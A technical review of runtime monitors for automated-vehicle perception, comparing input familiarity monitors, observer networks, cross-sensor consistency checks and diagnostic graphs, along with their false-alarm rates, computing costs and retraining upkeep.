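PatchCore compares patches of the image with stored normal patches. It almost always ranked frames with a strange object as more suspicious than frames without one, but its anomaly map hardly showed where the object was. Genilotti and colleagues suggest that this is because PatchCore ignores each patch's position in the scene. It may also have responded to something else that differed in those frames. Either way, a near-perfect score for whole images does not prove that a monitor has found the object.

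### Discarding three images in four

Keser and colleagues also tested whether familiarity predicts segmentation errors. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and ran them on the Indian Driving Dataset. They used the Grounding DINO monitor to rank the images by familiarity, then measured segmentation quality on only the most familiar ones.

Their main measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and labelled regions of a class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over all classes.

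| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Segmentation quality rose with familiarity for all three networks, although the monitor had no access to any of them. This is good evidence that one input monitor can serve several networks. However, the test included only segmentation networks, so it does not show that the monitor also predicts a detector's missed objects or a classifier's wrong labels.

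The gain is also modest for the number of images discarded. With ResNet-50, discarding 75% of the images raised mIoU by 5.8 percentage points, and the network still made many errors on the rest. The higher mIoU doesn't account for what happens during the discarded frames. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a perfect response to every alarm, equivalent to a completely reliable handover to a completely reliable driver. If a one-hour drive had the same mix of images, that driver would be in control for 45 minutes. If familiar and unfamiliar frames alternated, control would keep switching between the driver and the system.

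The usual threshold, set to accept 95% of Cityscapes images, would be stricter still. When Keser and colleagues used it, the monitor rejected almost every Indian image. That could be the right decision for a vehicle untested in India, but it doesn't help in choosing between Indian frames. To use the ranking in the table, engineers would need a much looser threshold, preferably set with labelled Indian images.

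### One ranking for different errors

An input monitor gives every task the same score for a frame. Setting a different threshold for each task helps only partly, because every task still uses the same ranking of frames. Suppose low sun makes the sign classifier fail but not the segmentation network, while fog has the opposite effect. If the monitor rates a sunny frame as less familiar than a foggy one, any segmentation threshold that flags the foggy frame also raises a false alarm on the sunny one.

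Keser and colleagues defend scoring the whole image by arguing that a change in one part makes undetected changes elsewhere likely, so the vehicle should reprocess the entire frame. This makes sense for fog or a dirty lens, but it is less convincing for a box lying on an otherwise ordinary road, where the vehicle mainly needs to know the box's position.

Several specific checks can get more information from an encoder than the single score does. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) combines such checks into rules about how a scene should develop. One rule is that a robot holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box. Engineers can see from the broken rule why the alarm was raised, but they have to think of each rule in advance.

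### Observer networks

An observer network gives up some generality to learn about actual errors. Bursuc defines it as a second network, connected to a target network and trained to predict the target's failures. ConfidNet is one example. Another is ObsNet, which Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Triggering Failures*. For each pixel of an image x, it estimates

Obs(x, r) ≈ probability that Seg(x) ≠ y

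where Seg(x) is the segmentation network's label, y is the correct class and r contains activations from several of the network's layers.

Besnier and colleagues compute the altered images for ObsNet's training as

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the segmentation loss) · Ω

Here ε sets the size of the change, and Ω is 1 inside a randomly shaped region and 0 elsewhere. Training the segmentation network on such images lowered its mIoU on CamVid from 49.6% to 41.6%, which is a good reason to train a separate observer instead.

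On CamVid street scenes with pasted animals, ObsNet reached an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.851 for ConfidNet and 0.832 for the top softmax probability. Monte Carlo dropout reached 0.901 but needed 50 runs per image. On real photographs with motorcycles and trains as the unknown objects, ObsNet's lead over softmax was smaller (0.828 versus 0.801).

Besnier and colleagues also tested ObsNet with parts removed. Without the altered training images, it scored 0.891. Removing the camera image from that version lowered the score only to 0.882, but removing the segmentation network's activations instead lowered it to 0.744. The activations therefore contain useful evidence that an input monitor does not use. The comparison is indirect, however, because ObsNet lacks the broad training of the encoders that Keser and colleagues used.

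The observer method can be applied to other tasks, and Bursuc gives the example of networks that predict a number instead of a class. But each observer learns the errors of one network, so a vehicle with three perception networks would need three observers. Bursuc also notes that ObsNet does not locate unknown objects precisely and that its score does not identify the type of uncertainty.

### Monitoring a shared backbone

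When several tasks share a backbone, one monitor can read the features they all use. *DriveFoundry* (2026) describes a current driving model, Xiaomi-Drive-o1, whose single backbone turns the recent driving history h into shared features, H = E(h). Each of five tasks then processes H with its own layers. If fog removes a cyclist from H, all five tasks miss the cyclist, so an alarm based on H could apply to all of them.

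Engineers could build such a monitor by fitting a density model to H. The model would again give one familiarity score and one ranking for all tasks, although the score would now reflect weaknesses of that particular backbone. Engineers could instead train a small observer for each task to predict that task's errors from H. The observers would share most of the computation and still give separate warnings, but each would need its own record of failures.

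*Panoptic Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) describes a network that shares part of this work across tasks. One module searches features from a common backbone for signs of unknown objects, and two decoders then label the pixels and separate individual objects. The network substantially outperformed its baselines on extended versions of Cityscapes and BDD100K. This is evidence that related tasks can share a search for unknown objects, but the network is not designed to catch ordinary errors, such as a pedestrian labelled as road.

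In robotics, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that covers many different jobs, for models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Linear functions trained on the model's activations estimate how far a job has progressed, and the monitor raises an alarm when progress departs from the expected course. Progress is a common measure for jobs as different as opening a drawer and stacking cups. Perception tasks have no natural common measure, so engineers would have to define one, such as whether any task has lost a nearby road user.

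### Vision-language models as monitors

A vision-language model accepts both images and text, so an engineer can ask it what is wrong with a frame instead of relying on a familiarity score. Researchers are now widely assessing these models for perception and monitoring in cars, according to *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026). Some uses are still close to input monitoring. For example, Heng and Soh use CLIP to detect covariate shift without training on examples of it, as described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).

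*CRUISE* (2026) uses a vision-language model to mark which parts of a camera image are unreliable. The vehicle gives those parts less weight when it combines camera data with data from other sensors. When the researchers blurred or overexposed a whole image, the model assigned higher uncertainty to the most degraded areas. Average precision for object detection was about 3.8% higher than with a baseline that lacked the uncertainty estimates.

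This design gives the vehicle a way to respond as well as a warning, and every task that uses the combined data can benefit. However, the map marks poor image quality, so it may show nothing unusual when a detector misses a pedestrian in a clear image.

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path, which gives a monitor something else to check. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), a second model judges whether the path fits the reasoning. The best version also received the vehicle's position relative to the lane. False alarms were still common, and some unsafe paths fitted the reasoning. If a driving model misses a cyclist, it may reason that the road is clear and choose a path to match.

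## Can perception modules check one another?

An automated vehicle often has several sources of information about the same stretch of road. If the lidar detector detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and the camera detector finds nothing there, at least one of them is probably wrong. A monitor can use these disagreements to detect a missed object without reading any network's activations. Working out which module made the mistake is harder.

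### Two modules reveal a fault, three can locate it

When the lidar detector reports a cyclist and the camera detector does not, comparing their outputs alone cannot show whether the camera detector missed a real cyclist or the lidar detector reported one that wasn't there.

A radar detector adds two more comparisons. The table shows the results when at most one module is wrong, assuming that a wrong module always disagrees with a correct one.

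| Faulty module | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |

Each row of the table is different, so the pattern of disagreement identifies the faulty module when there is only one. With two faulty modules, the pattern can be misleading. If lidar and radar both miss the cyclist, they agree with each other and disagree with the camera. This matches the table's row for a faulty camera, so a majority vote would wrongly identify the camera as faulty.

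### The diagnostic graph

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) extends this reasoning to a whole perception system. It uses a graph whose nodes are either failure modes, such as a wrong class in the camera's list of obstacles, or tests, with lines connecting each test to the failure modes it checks. The graph can also include known relations, such as that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

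The simplest method looks for the smallest set of failures that could explain the test results. In the cyclist example, a camera failure alone explains both disagreements, while explaining them by lidar and radar failures requires both sensors to fail, so the method identifies the camera as faulty.

A graph is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify the active failures correctly, provided there are no more than κ of them. Antonante and colleagues take a condition for this from earlier work on computers with several processors. It assumes that each test compares two failure modes, passes if neither is active and fails if exactly one is. If both are active, the test may pass or fail. A graph with N failure modes is then κ-diagnosable if

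- κ is at most (N − 1) / 2
- at least κ tests check each failure mode
- for each whole number q from 0 to κ − 1, every group of N − 2κ + q failure modes shares tests with more than q failure modes outside the group

If each module has one failure mode, the limit for two modules is 1/2, so κ is 0 and the tests cannot identify a single fault. With three modules and all three comparisons, the limit is 1. Two tests check each module, and each module shares tests with two others, so the graph meets all the conditions for κ = 1. A fourth module raises the limit to 3/2, which still allows only one fault, so κ stays at 1. Identifying two faults takes five modules that all check one another.

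Real tests also raise false alarms and miss faults. A probabilistic version therefore gives each test a probability dᵢ of detecting failure i and a probability aᵢ of a false alarm when failure i is absent:

P(pass) = Π (1 − dᵢ) over active failures × Π (1 − aᵢ) over inactive ones

If the camera has failed (d = 0.9) and the lidar is working (a = 0.05), their comparison passes with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A factor graph combines these probabilities across all tests with how often each failure usually occurs, and is used to search for the most likely set of failures. This search can also classify a failed test as a false alarm.

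### Eighteen tests in a simulator

Antonante and colleagues tried the method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a driving simulator. Apollo has detectors for camera, lidar and radar and a module that fuses their results. Each of the four produces a list of obstacles, which gives six pairs of lists to compare. For each pair, three tests checked whether the lists had the same number of obstacles, whether matched obstacles were within 2.5 metres of each other, and whether their classes agreed.

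The table gives the accuracy of four methods at identifying failures in 165 test samples.

| Method | Failures in outputs | Failures in modules |
|---|---|---|
| Blame everything that a failed test checks | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Blame the less reliable module | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Find the smallest explanation | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% |

The accuracy figures for outputs overstate the factor graph's performance because most failure modes were inactive. Each sample has 12 possible output failures, which makes 1,980 across all samples, and the published precision and recall imply that only 146 were active. A monitor that never reported a failure would have been 92.6% accurate. The factor graph found 98 of the 146, missing about a third, and reported 17 failures that were not there. For module failures, it did slightly worse than a fixed ranking with radar as the most trusted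 and the camera as the least.

A simple rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, correctly identified whether anything was wrong in 89.1% of samples. The factor graph was correct in 88.5% when judged on outputs and 64.9% when judged on modules.

The theoretical guarantee depends heavily on how reliable the tests are. Apollo's graph is 5-diagnosable if every test is perfect, and 3-diagnosable if a test can miss a fault only when all the failures it checks are active. If a test can miss any fault, there is no guarantee. Antonante and colleagues describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build, and they assumed it when they ran the smallest-explanation method.

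In another scenario, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera detector did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres both the camera and lidar detectors missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the first alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

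### Comparing edges across tasks

Modules that perform different tasks can check each other if their outputs have something in common. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses edges for this. A pedestrian's outline, for example, should appear as a change of colour in the camera image, of class in the segmentation and of distance in the depth map.

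In one design, the network has one encoder and separate decoders for segmentation and depth. The monitor extracts edges from the image and both outputs, then measures the edge similarity of each of the three pairs. It raises an alarm if at least two similarities fall below their thresholds. Training also includes a loss that rewards matching edges, which makes later mismatches easier to detect.

The table shows the share of altered images that the monitor detected, with its thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on clean images. FGSM and PGD are adversarial attacks.

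| Change to the image | Dataset | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Cityscapes | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FGSM | KITTI | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| PGD | KITTI | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | KITTI | 6% | 6% | 12% | 99% |

The monitor reliably caught strong attacks, but it often missed weak PGD attacks on KITTI, even though they badly damaged the network's outputs. Voting among three comparisons added little. Averaged over six strengths of FGSM on Cityscapes, the full monitor detected 75% of attacked images, and comparing only the image with the depth map detected 73%.

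Klingner and colleagues did not test ordinary perception errors, and edges may be a poor way to detect some of them. A bus labelled as a truck keeps the same outline. A missing pedestrian changes the edges, but only in a small part of the frame, and the monitor scores the whole image. Klingner and colleagues suggest scoring patches instead, which might help detect such small changes.

### Objects that disappear between frames

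A detector may find a car in one frame and miss it in the next. *Failing to Learn* (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) finds these misses with a tracker, which follows each detected car and predicts its bounding box in the current frame. If no detection overlaps the predicted box by at least half, the method marks the box as a possible missed car.

They also compare the two views from a stereo camera. The monitor shifts each detection from the right image to the matching position in the left one and checks for a detection there. Both comparisons produce false candidates, for instance when the tracker drifts or creates a duplicate, so a small classifier assesses each candidate using features such as its size, position and overlap with other boxes.

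Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the detectors, tracker and classifiers on video game images and tested them on real KITTI scenes. The table gives average precision for identifying actual misses among the candidates.

| Detector | Tracker, all candidates | Tracker, with classifier | Stereo, all candidates | Stereo, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
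| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The two comparisons mostly found different errors. With the RRC detector, the tracker comparison flagged 1,335 errors and the stereo comparison flagged 1,509, but they had only 493 in common.

The 0.94 figure leaves out cars that the detector never finds in any frame or view, because they produce no candidates, so it is not the share of missed cars that the monitor catches. The change in F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is a better guide to the overall benefit. When Ramanagopal and colleagues added the flagged cars to the detector's output, F1 rose from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC but only from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN.

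The tracker also helps little when a car pulls out of a driveway and the detector misses it for the first ten frames. *TRIM* may have an advantage here because it follows activations rather than detected objects.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

Some designs combine disagreement checks with a planned response. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) describe an early version that requires at least two sensor sources to agree on every object in a zone around the vehicle. They tried it in a laboratory with a model car.

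The *Connected Dependability Cage* develops this into a larger architecture. Several AI models, using different sensors, each produce a list of objects. A function monitor compares the lists inside a safety zone whose size and shape depend on the vehicle's speed, steering angle and braking distance. Limiting the comparison to this zone avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect. If a model's list conflicts with the majority, a voter excludes it, and the system fuses the remaining lists.

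A vote cannot help if none of the models has learned to recognise an object. The architecture therefore includes an anomaly monitor that looks for unfamiliar content in the sensor data. Its alarm is meant to switch the vehicle to a fallback that does not use machine learning. The fallback groups nearby lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It provides less detail than the AI models, but should provide enough for the vehicle to continue cautiously or stop.

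The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one scene, they attached a picture of a car to a box on the road. The camera model labelled it a truck, and the lidar model did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the function monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

In the other scene, a person lay on the ground in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recorded data, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the model learned the recorded scene, but not that it would recognise people lying down elsewhere.

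These are demonstrations and give no rates of missed errors or false alarms. Only two perception models ran on the car, so a majority vote could not identify which one was wrong. A car can make an emergency stop without knowing which model is faulty, but it needs to know this to exclude that model and keep driving.

### When modules fail together

The main objection to consistency checks is that modules often make the same mistake, so their outputs agree but are wrong. This may happen because they share a backbone, training images or a camera with a dirty lens.

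Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often classifiers fail on the same images. If two networks each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose each network fails on 1% of images. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1 image in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about 60 in 10,000, so the second network shares most of the first one's errors. (Two wrong classifiers can still disagree if they choose different wrong labels, but two detectors that miss the same pedestrian cannot.)

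In experiments, pairs of networks trained on the same images had a correlation of about 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Training the networks on separate images lowered this to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing the architecture as well made almost no further difference. The correlation was close to 1 on the images where the networks were most confident, although errors there are presumably rare.

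Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate. The experiments used small networks and simple images, so the exact correlations may not apply to driving. The experiments are still good evidence against assuming that separately trained networks fail independently.

Independence also affects how much test data is needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that, under their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Two fully independent systems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as much data as the direct test.

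### Using different sensors

The usual approach is to compare sensors that work in different ways. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) points out that bad weather affects radar much less often than cameras, while metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but the camera may miss an object, while the lidar may report one that isn't there because particles in the air reflect its laser.

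To benefit from these differences, a vehicle has to keep the sensors' results separate long enough to compare them. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that combining every sensor into one channel provides redundancy without independence. It proposes separate channels that could each support safe driving, such as one with cameras and another with radar and lidar.

Using different sensors reduces shared failures but does not eliminate them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), lists rain, snow, dust and dirt as problems for cameras, lidar and radar alike. Fog affects both cameras and lidar. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing their networks the same 3D digits from different directions. This reduced the correlation between the networks' errors more than their other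 methods did, but the errors still weren't independent. In the deer scenario, camera and lidar failed together even though they work on different principles.

Each added sensor also needs its own perception software, training data and calibration. Poor alignment or timing can make two correct modules disagree. The sensors must cover the same area, because an object that leaves one sensor's view can no longer be cross-checked, as happened with the deer.

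The vehicle then needs a rule for acting on disagreements. If any single sensor can trigger braking, the vehicle will brake for every sensor's false detections. If two sensors must agree, it may fail to brake for a pedestrian in fog whom the radar detects but the camera and lidar miss.

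## What does each design cost in false alarms, computing and upkeep?

A perception system produces new outputs several times a second, so even a small false alarm rate can cause many alarms on one drive. Yatbaz and colleagues tested TRIM, the lidar monitor that follows a detector's activations over several frames, on 6,019 frames recorded at two per second, or about 50 minutes of driving. The detector missed at least one object in 918 frames and none in the other 5,101.

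At 95% recall, the best version of TRIM flags about 870 of the 918 bad frames. It also flags about 3,870 good ones, a false alarm rate of 75.9%. Only 18% of its alarms are correct, compared with 15% for a monitor that flags frames at random. The table shows the same calculation for lower recall.

| Recall | Correct alarms | False alarms | False alarms per minute | Share of alarms that are correct |
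|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 24 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 51 | 22% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 65 | 20% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 77 | 18% |

The higher the recall, the more false alarms it takes to catch each additional bad frame. Raising recall from 50% to 80% adds about 5 false alarms for each extra bad frame caught, and raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 13. Neighbouring frames look alike, so many of these alarms would merge into longer ones, and a driver would notice fewer separate warnings. But at 95% recall, the alarm would still be on 79% of the time.

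A limit of one false alarm per hour would be far stricter. At two frames per second, an hour contains about 6,100 good frames, so the monitor could flag only 0.016% of them. TRIM flags 23.9% of good frames even at 50% recall. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as a signal that takes little computing and should be combined with other evidence.

Monitors with much better error rates can also raise far more false alarms than correct ones when failures are rare. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) describes a monitor trained to predict failures that would require a person to take control of an automated vehicle. It used camera images, planned paths and data such as speed and steering angle. It predicted over 86% of these failures seven seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate below 15%. Suppose that one in 1,000 ten-second stretches of driving ends in such a failure.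 In 1,000 stretches, or 2.8 hours, the monitor would probably catch the one failure, but it could also raise up to 150 false alarms.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that put both sides of this trade-off on one scale. Safety gain is the danger that the monitor removes, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the normal operation lost to false alarms. If each frame is counted separately, all three can be expressed as shares of all frames. TRIM at 95% recall then has a safety gain of 14.5%, a residual hazard of 0.8% and an availability cost of 64.3%. At 50% recall, the figures are 7.6%, 7.6% and 20.3%.

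### When any monitor can raise the alarm

Suppose a vehicle has three monitors that each flag 5% of good frames, and their false alarms are independent. If any one of them can raise the alarm, the vehicle gets a false alarm on 14.3% of good frames (1 − 0.95³). To lower the total to 5%, engineers would have to limit each monitor's false alarm rate to 1.7%, and each would then miss more failures.

Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms, but by how much depends on how often the monitors make the same mistakes. The table assumes that each monitor catches 80% of failures. In the columns for a correlation of 0.5, the three monitors produce identical outputs on half of the frames and independent outputs on the rest.

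| Monitors needed for an alarm | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.5 | Failures caught, independent | Failures caught, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14.3% | 9.6% | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| Any two | 0.7% | 2.9% | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 2.5% | 51.2% | 65.6% |

If the monitors are independent, a two-of-three vote gives fewer false alarms and catches more failures than any single monitor. Correlation between the monitors removes much of that advantage. If they always agreed, every voting rule would give 5% false alarms and catch 80% of failures.

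Voting also requires the monitors to check for the same failure. A monitor for the traffic-sign classifier is not designed to react when the detector misses a pedestrian, so a vote between monitors for different tasks would suppress correct alarms. Separate monitors for each task therefore usually need the "any one" rule, which produces more false alarms in total. Engineers can reduce the effect of false alarms by giving each alarm its own response. If the sign monitor's alarm only makes the vehicle wait for another view of the sign, its false alarms do not cause needless stops.

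The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues shows the trade-off on real outputs. Their monitors run in series and an image has to pass all of them, which amounts to the "any one" rule. On normal images, adding the failure monitor to the monitor for unfamiliar inputs raised the share of images with a caught failure from 4.1% to 7.1%. It could also have raised false alarms from 15.0% of images to as much as 21.6%, depending on how much the two monitors' false alarms overlap.

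### What the monitors add to the computing load

Monitors that read activations need little extra computing because the perception network has already computed the features. TRIM's temporal network takes 0.159 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor. That figure excludes extracting the activations, moving them between processors and summarising them. The summarising takes less than another millisecond on a powerful graphics card. Layer Feature Attention, the camera monitor that combines four backbone stages, has 1.8 million parameters, compared with 11.2 million for earlier monitors that process full activation maps. Keser and Knoll report that all of these run in less than a millisecond. A vehicle could run one such monitor for each task with little extra computing, so computing time is a weak argument against separate monitors of this kind.

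Sampling methods need more computing because they run the network repeatedly on each image. The Monte Carlo dropout baseline in the ObsNet experiments needed 50 runs per image. If one run took 20 milliseconds, 50 in a row would take a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. Running them in parallel shortens the delay but needs more hardware, and each additional task multiplies the work again. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that methods with provably accurate uncertainty estimates are intractable in real time, and that the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical use.

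An input monitor built on a vision foundation model adds a second large network to the vehicle, but one pass through it serves every task. The amount of computing depends on the encoder. In tests by Keser and colleagues, a DINO encoder that divides the image into patches 8 pixels wide did better on Lost and Found than one with 16-pixel patches (AUROC 0.87 against 0.84, with a Gaussian mixture), but it has four times as many patches to process.

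Simplifying the score can reduce accuracy only slightly. With one CLIP encoder, comparing each image with the average training vector instead of all the training vectors lowered the AUROC only from 0.94 to 0.93. Keser and colleagues also point to Grounding DINO Edge, a faster version of their best encoder, as a sign that real-time use is feasible. Because fog lasts for many frames, the monitor could check only some of them to reduce computing further, but it might then react late to an object that appears suddenly.

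Consistency checks take little computing if the vehicle already runs the modules they compare, but much more if engineers have to add a module just to break ties.

A vehicle may also respond to an alarm by computing more, for example by running a stronger model on the doubtful frame. Cong and Luong (2026) tested whether such extra computing improves driving decisions in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*. They ran the same detector at low and high resolution and passed each list of detected objects to a braking controller. They scored the controller's commands against the true scene, with penalties for braking too little, braking needlessly and changing command.

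The higher resolution changed that score in only 273 of 3,376 nuScenes frames. Across all the datasets and controllers, between 34% and 62% of the changes made the score worse. In one frame, the high-resolution detector found a bus that the lower-resolution one had missed, but the system wrongly placed the bus in the car's path and braked hard.

In a larger test on 850 scenes, using high resolution on every frame did not reliably reduce the braking penalty, but a perfect chooser that could use it on only one frame in five reduced the penalty by 31%. Learned choosers achieved part of this gain, but most lost their advantage once Cong and Luong counted the computing the choosers themselves used. The test scored each decision separately, so the results do not show how errors would build up over a drive.

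### What happens when engineers retrain a model

Retraining a detector changes its activations and its mistakes. Engineers then have to run the new detector on labelled frames, record its errors, retrain monitors such as TRIM or Layer Feature Attention, and choose new thresholds. They can reuse old labels, but only from frames they kept out of the detector's training. Keser and Knoll set aside 20% of the labelled KITTI images for their monitor, about 1,500 images that the detector could not learn from.

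Monitors based on stored activation ranges or Mahalanobis distance can be fitted using the ordinary training images, without a record of failures. However, they need access to the network's inner layers and must be refitted after each retraining. Monitors built into the perception model are harder to maintain. Ferreira and colleagues point out that when a network learns to predict and to reject its own predictions together, any change to the monitor means retraining the whole model.

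If the tasks share a backbone, retraining it changes the features for every task, so engineers have to refit every monitor that reads those features. Retraining one of three separate networks leaves the monitors for the other two valid.

The input monitor avoids most of this because it doesn't use the perception model. Engineers can retrain all three perception networks on the same images without changing the monitor. If they add images from a new city, they need to refit the density model, but this requires no labels and no change to the encoder. Consistency checks use only the networks' outputs, but a new detector may place its boxes differently or fail at a different rate, so engineers have to recheck the matching distances and any assumed failure rates.

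*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) measured what failure labels and access to a model's internals add to a monitor. The study covered LaneSegNet, which draws a lane map from camera images, and VAD, which plans a path directly from such images. A frame counted as a failure if LaneSegNet's matched lanes were off by more than 0.5 metres on average, or if VAD's planned path was off by more than 2 metres on average.

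On one set of LaneSegNet's inner features, a monitor that scored only unfamiliarity reached an AUROC of 0.729. Training on recorded failures raised this to 0.773. Access to the inner features helped less than the failure labels did, as the next table shows.

| Monitor reads | LaneSegNet: AUROC | VAD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Inner features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (and, for VAD, the vehicle's state and driving command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |

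Adding the inner features to the output-based monitors did not clearly improve them. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC fell slightly, to 0.811. The result for VAD could be partly circular, because the monitor's input includes the same planned path that defines the error. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other kinds of failure, such as contact with the road edge, and again found no clear benefit from inner features.

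This result is encouraging for a carmaker that cannot inspect its supplier's network, although an output-based monitor still needs failure labels. The result may not extend to missed objects, because the LaneSegNet test left out frames in which no predicted lane matched a real one and measured accuracy only on matched lanes. TRIM's advantage over output-based monitoring is also uncertain, because its only output-based baselines used the top confidence score. A monitor that also used the number, size and position of the boxes would be a fairer comparison.

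### What the vehicle can do with an alarm

After a frame-level alarm, the vehicle can mostly only slow down, stop or hand over control, while an alarm that identifies a sensor allows a milder response. Kuhn trained a separate monitor for each sensor and weighted each sensor's data by its predicted chance of success, which improved an object detector's performance by 4.6%.

An alarm for one region lets the vehicle check that region again. Kuhn also built a system that finds regions a segmentation network has probably mislabelled and classifies them a second time. It correctly classified 63% of the road users in those regions. When a single object's class is in doubt, Ferreira and colleagues suggest using a broader one. If the classifier cannot reliably tell whether an object is a car or a truck, the system could label it "vehicle", which may be specific enough for planning.

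Some repairs depend on knowing the cause of the failure. Software can remove haze from an image if the monitor identifies fog, but running the same network again cannot classify a dog if the network has no dog class.

More detailed alarms also make false alarms less harmful. Needlessly reclassifying a small region wastes some computing, whereas a needless emergency stop can cause a crash. Engineers can therefore set a more sensitive threshold for a monitor whose alarms trigger only mild responses.

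### Which errors threaten the planned path

Even a correct alarm can be unnecessary. If the detector misses a parked car on a side street that the vehicle will not enter, that error has no effect on the drive. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that perception failures happen too often for the vehicle to perform a safety manoeuvre each time. Their monitor raises an alarm only if a failure makes the planned path much riskier.

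It starts from a failure that another monitor has already identified, such as a cyclist seen by radar but missing from the final list of objects. It builds an alternative scene that includes the cyclist, then predicts many possible futures for both scenes. Each future gets a risk score, based for example on the time left before a collision. If A is the risk in the perceived scene and B the risk in the alternative, the monitor estimates

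P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

The threshold θ adapts to the scene. In the best version, 99% of the futures in the perceived scene have a risk of θ or less. The vehicle cannot observe how A and B depend on each other, so the monitor calculates the lowest possible value of this probability and raises an alarm if that value exceeds 0.9.

Suppose the missed cyclist is about to cross the vehicle's path, and only 5% of the futures in the alternative scene stay at or below θ. Ignoring sampling error, the lowest possible value is 1 − 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.95, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the cyclist is riding away and 96% of the futures stay at or below θ, the lowest possible value is about 0.03, and the vehicle drives on.

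Antonante and colleagues tested the method in 100 simulated scenarios with perception failures, 24 of which led to a collision. They compared it with a monitor that uses the probability of a collision and with one that assumes the worst about how everyone will drive.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | Average warning before collision | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.81 | 0.92 | 4.72 s | 0.29 s |
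| Collision probability | 0.28 | 0.92 | 4.33 s | 0.25 s |
| Worst-case driving | 0.24 | 0.96 | 7.10 s | 0.01 s |

The worst-case monitor was no more selective than an alarm in every scenario, which would have had a precision of 0.24. The relative-risk monitor caught 22 of the 24 collisions with five false alarms. It is slower than TRIM, mainly because predicting how other road users will move takes 0.22 seconds, though a faster predictor could shorten that time.

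The result covers only the last step of a complete monitor. Antonante and colleagues designed the scenarios by hand and built the alternative scenes from the true positions of objects, with a little noise added. A real vehicle would have to work out what it had missed. A disagreement between radar and camera often shows this, but a frame-level alarm from TRIM does not.

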